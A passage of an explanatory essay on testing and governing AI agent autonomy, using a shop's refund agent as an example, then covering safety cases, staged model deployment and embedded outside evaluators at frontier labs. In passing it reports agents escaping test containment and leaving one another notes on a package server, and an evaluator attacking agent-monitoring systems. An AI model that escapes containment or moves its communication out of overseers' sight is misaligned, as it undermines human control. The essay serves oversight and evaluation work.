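| Sandbox | Everything, with invented customers | No double payment, payment before an identity check or use of the planted password in 400 tickets | The developer fixes the cause and tests again with new tickets |
| Shadow run, 20 days | Propose refunds that nobody pays | At most 14 wrong proposals in 2,000 real tickets | The clerk goes on approving every payment |
| Capped live trial, 30 days | Pay refunds of up to $20 alone, and no more than $200 a day in total | No double payment, and no response from the payment service that the sandbox had never produced | The developer adds the case to the sandbox and starts again there |
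| Review afterwards | Pay refunds of up to $100 alone, with a higher daily limit | The clerk reviews 20 tickets each morning | The clerk approves every payment again |

With 14 errors in 2,000 tickets, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is just under 1.1%. An agent whose true error rate is 0.5% has about a 92% chance of passing. A run of 1,000 tickets would be quicker, but the shop could then allow only five errors, and the same agent would have a 62% chance of passing. An agent that makes 15 errors in the 2,000-ticket run has to fail, because a shop that extends the run by a few days after every failure will eventually pass a bad agent by luck.

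During the shadow run, the clerk should decide each case before seeing the agent's proposal. Otherwise the clerk may just agree with the proposal, making the agent look more accurate than it is. A second person should settle disagreements, since the clerk will sometimes be wrong.

The live trial then shows how the agent behaves after money has moved. The daily limit caps the shop's wrong payouts in the trial at $6,000. The refund tool should enforce both limits.

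### Accuracy isn't enough

When the clerk no longer approves payments, the agent's decision to refer a doubtful ticket becomes the last check before the money goes out. A high success rate doesn't show that the agent makes this decision well. The READY study found that agents' task accuracy was largely unrelated to how well they referred uncertain cases to people.

For example, suppose two versions of the refund agent would each get 20 of 400 tickets wrong if they decided them all, and each refers 40 tickets to the clerk. Version A's referrals include 16 of the 20 it would have got wrong. Version B's include only two, which is no better than picking tickets at random. The clerk has the same amount of work with either version, but A makes four wrong decisions and B makes 18. As long as the clerk approves every payment, the shop might not notice the difference.

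The tester can measure this by running each ticket twice, once with the option to refer it and once without. The results should include the share of would-be errors that the agent refers. They should also include the share of tickets it refers needlessly out of those it would have handled correctly, because an agent that refers every ticket avoids every error but saves nobody any work.

### When to lower autonomy again

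Raising the agent's autonomy takes weeks of evidence, but the shop shouldn't wait for proof before lowering it. Events such as a double payment, a payment without an identity check, or a monitoring failure should restore approvals immediately and automatically, before the shop investigates.

Other triggers have to allow for some ordinary errors. The clerk reviews 200 tickets in ten days and should find about one error if the agent's error rate is still 0.5%. The shop could restore approvals when the clerk finds three or more in ten days. If the rate has risen to 3%, this trigger goes off within ten days about 94% of the time. If the rate is still 0.5%, it goes off needlessly in about 8% of ten-day periods, or roughly three times a year. That seems acceptable, since a false alarm costs the shop about $40 a day in lost savings until someone investigates.

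To restore approvals, the shop needs someone to review the requests as well as a change in settings. If the shop has moved the clerk to other work, a hundred requests a day will pile up, and somebody will be tempted to turn the approvals off again. It's worth rehearsing the change for a day while nothing is wrong.

A change to the agent or its surroundings can also invalidate evidence that was good when the shop collected it. The shop can use the six assumptions to help judge how much testing it has to repeat.

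| Change | Assumption most affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Transfer, because the old results describe a different model | Restore approvals and repeat every step |
| The developer adds a store-credit tool | Coverage, because no test ticket offered both a refund and a credit | Keep the tool switched off until new sandbox tickets cover it |
| The refund ceiling rises to $1,000 | Coverage, because larger sums attract more determined fraudsters | Keep approvals above $100 and run a new capped trial |
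| The payment company updates its software | Fidelity | Update the mock service and rerun the stalled payments |
| The developer changes the logging | Observability | Plant known errors and check that the records reveal them |
| The person who judges the traces leaves | Governance | Name a successor before the next decision |

Repeating every step takes about 50 days. If the provider replaces the model every two months, the shop will spend most of the year testing. It can save time by testing the new model in the sandbox and the shadow run while the old one handles the tickets, if the old one is still available.

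### Safety cases

Test results need an accompanying argument for why they are enough to justify more autonomy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The shop's safety case could fit on two pages. It would state *D*, give the grade for each assumption with the supporting evidence, list what remains in *R*, and name the events that would restore approvals.

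AI companies are only beginning to work this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal. It doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

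That is a fair reason to be cautious about the method. An engineer can list most of the ways a valve might fail, but before July 2026 an argument for the safety of OpenAI's test environment probably wouldn't have mentioned agents leaving one another notes on a package server. A more ordinary weakness is that the people who write safety cases usually want the increase in autonomy to be approved. A developer can partly correct for this by asking a colleague to write the best case against the increase and giving both documents to whoever decides.

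### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a staged process for whole models. A model starts in research, then OpenAI's staff use it in their own work, and finally the public gets it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

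OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model, it leaves isolation and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before giving staff access, it tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor, partly by replaying records of work in Codex. Public release requires further evaluations, including automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use.

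Containment largely ends at the second stage, so the evidence that sandbox results transfer to real use has to be good by then. But the outside tests come later, just before the third stage, so a model could be working with OpenAI's source code before anyone outside the company has judged whether it should.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. Both pauses followed break-outs, so they show that the company will stop after something has gone wrong, which is easier than stopping because a document is unconvincing.

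### Who should judge the evidence?

A model's developer knows the most about it but also gains from releasing it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders, who have a commercial interest in the outcome, can therefore overrule the expert group.

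A deployer such as the shop knows its own tickets and what a mistake costs. It can't inspect how the provider trained the model, and it too saves money by removing approvals. For $100 refunds, a colleague from another department who reads fifty traces and has the power to say no is probably enough. A laboratory whose agents can reach its source code needs a more independent reviewer.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of employees. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Most outside evaluators of AI have tested models through an external interface, which reveals little about how a company monitors and restricts the agents it uses internally.

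METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The six-day investigation at OpenAI followed in the summer.

Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to be continuous and cover at least monitoring, security controls and alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and companies could redact sensitive facts but not unwelcome findings. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board.

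On-site evaluation has drawbacks for a company. Evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and staff have to spend time helping them. The company may also fear that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing, although finding such things is part of the reason for having them there.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let evaluators in, but on different terms.

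| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Six people, with selected models, training records and pre-approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
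| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models and selected alignment tests. OpenAI decides on requests for more | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR's team company hardware and office space. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

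OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

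This restriction seems the most serious. Someone who knows that staff dismissed an alert is more useful to an assessor than another thousand transcripts, but is also the least likely to talk with the company present. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The rules on publication cause a similar problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.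 It seems fair of Mowshowitz to welcome this first attempt, which no law required of OpenAI, while arguing that it falls short of Altman's promise.

Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, although Anthropic had the right to redact anything or veto publication. But they had worked only from Anthropic's own risk report. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe how much they relied on redacted material.

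This trade-off may be unavoidable, since the most informative evidence about a company's models is often what its competitors would most like to have. So outsiders have to trust METR's judgement where they can't check its reasoning. Trusting it is easier if several assessors examine the same question separately, which the current arrangements mostly don't provide for.

Transluce's agreement leaves a larger gap, because Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limit on publication matters little to a shop that buys access to a released model. It matters more to the public, because a company's internal models may be its most capable and can already be working with its source code.
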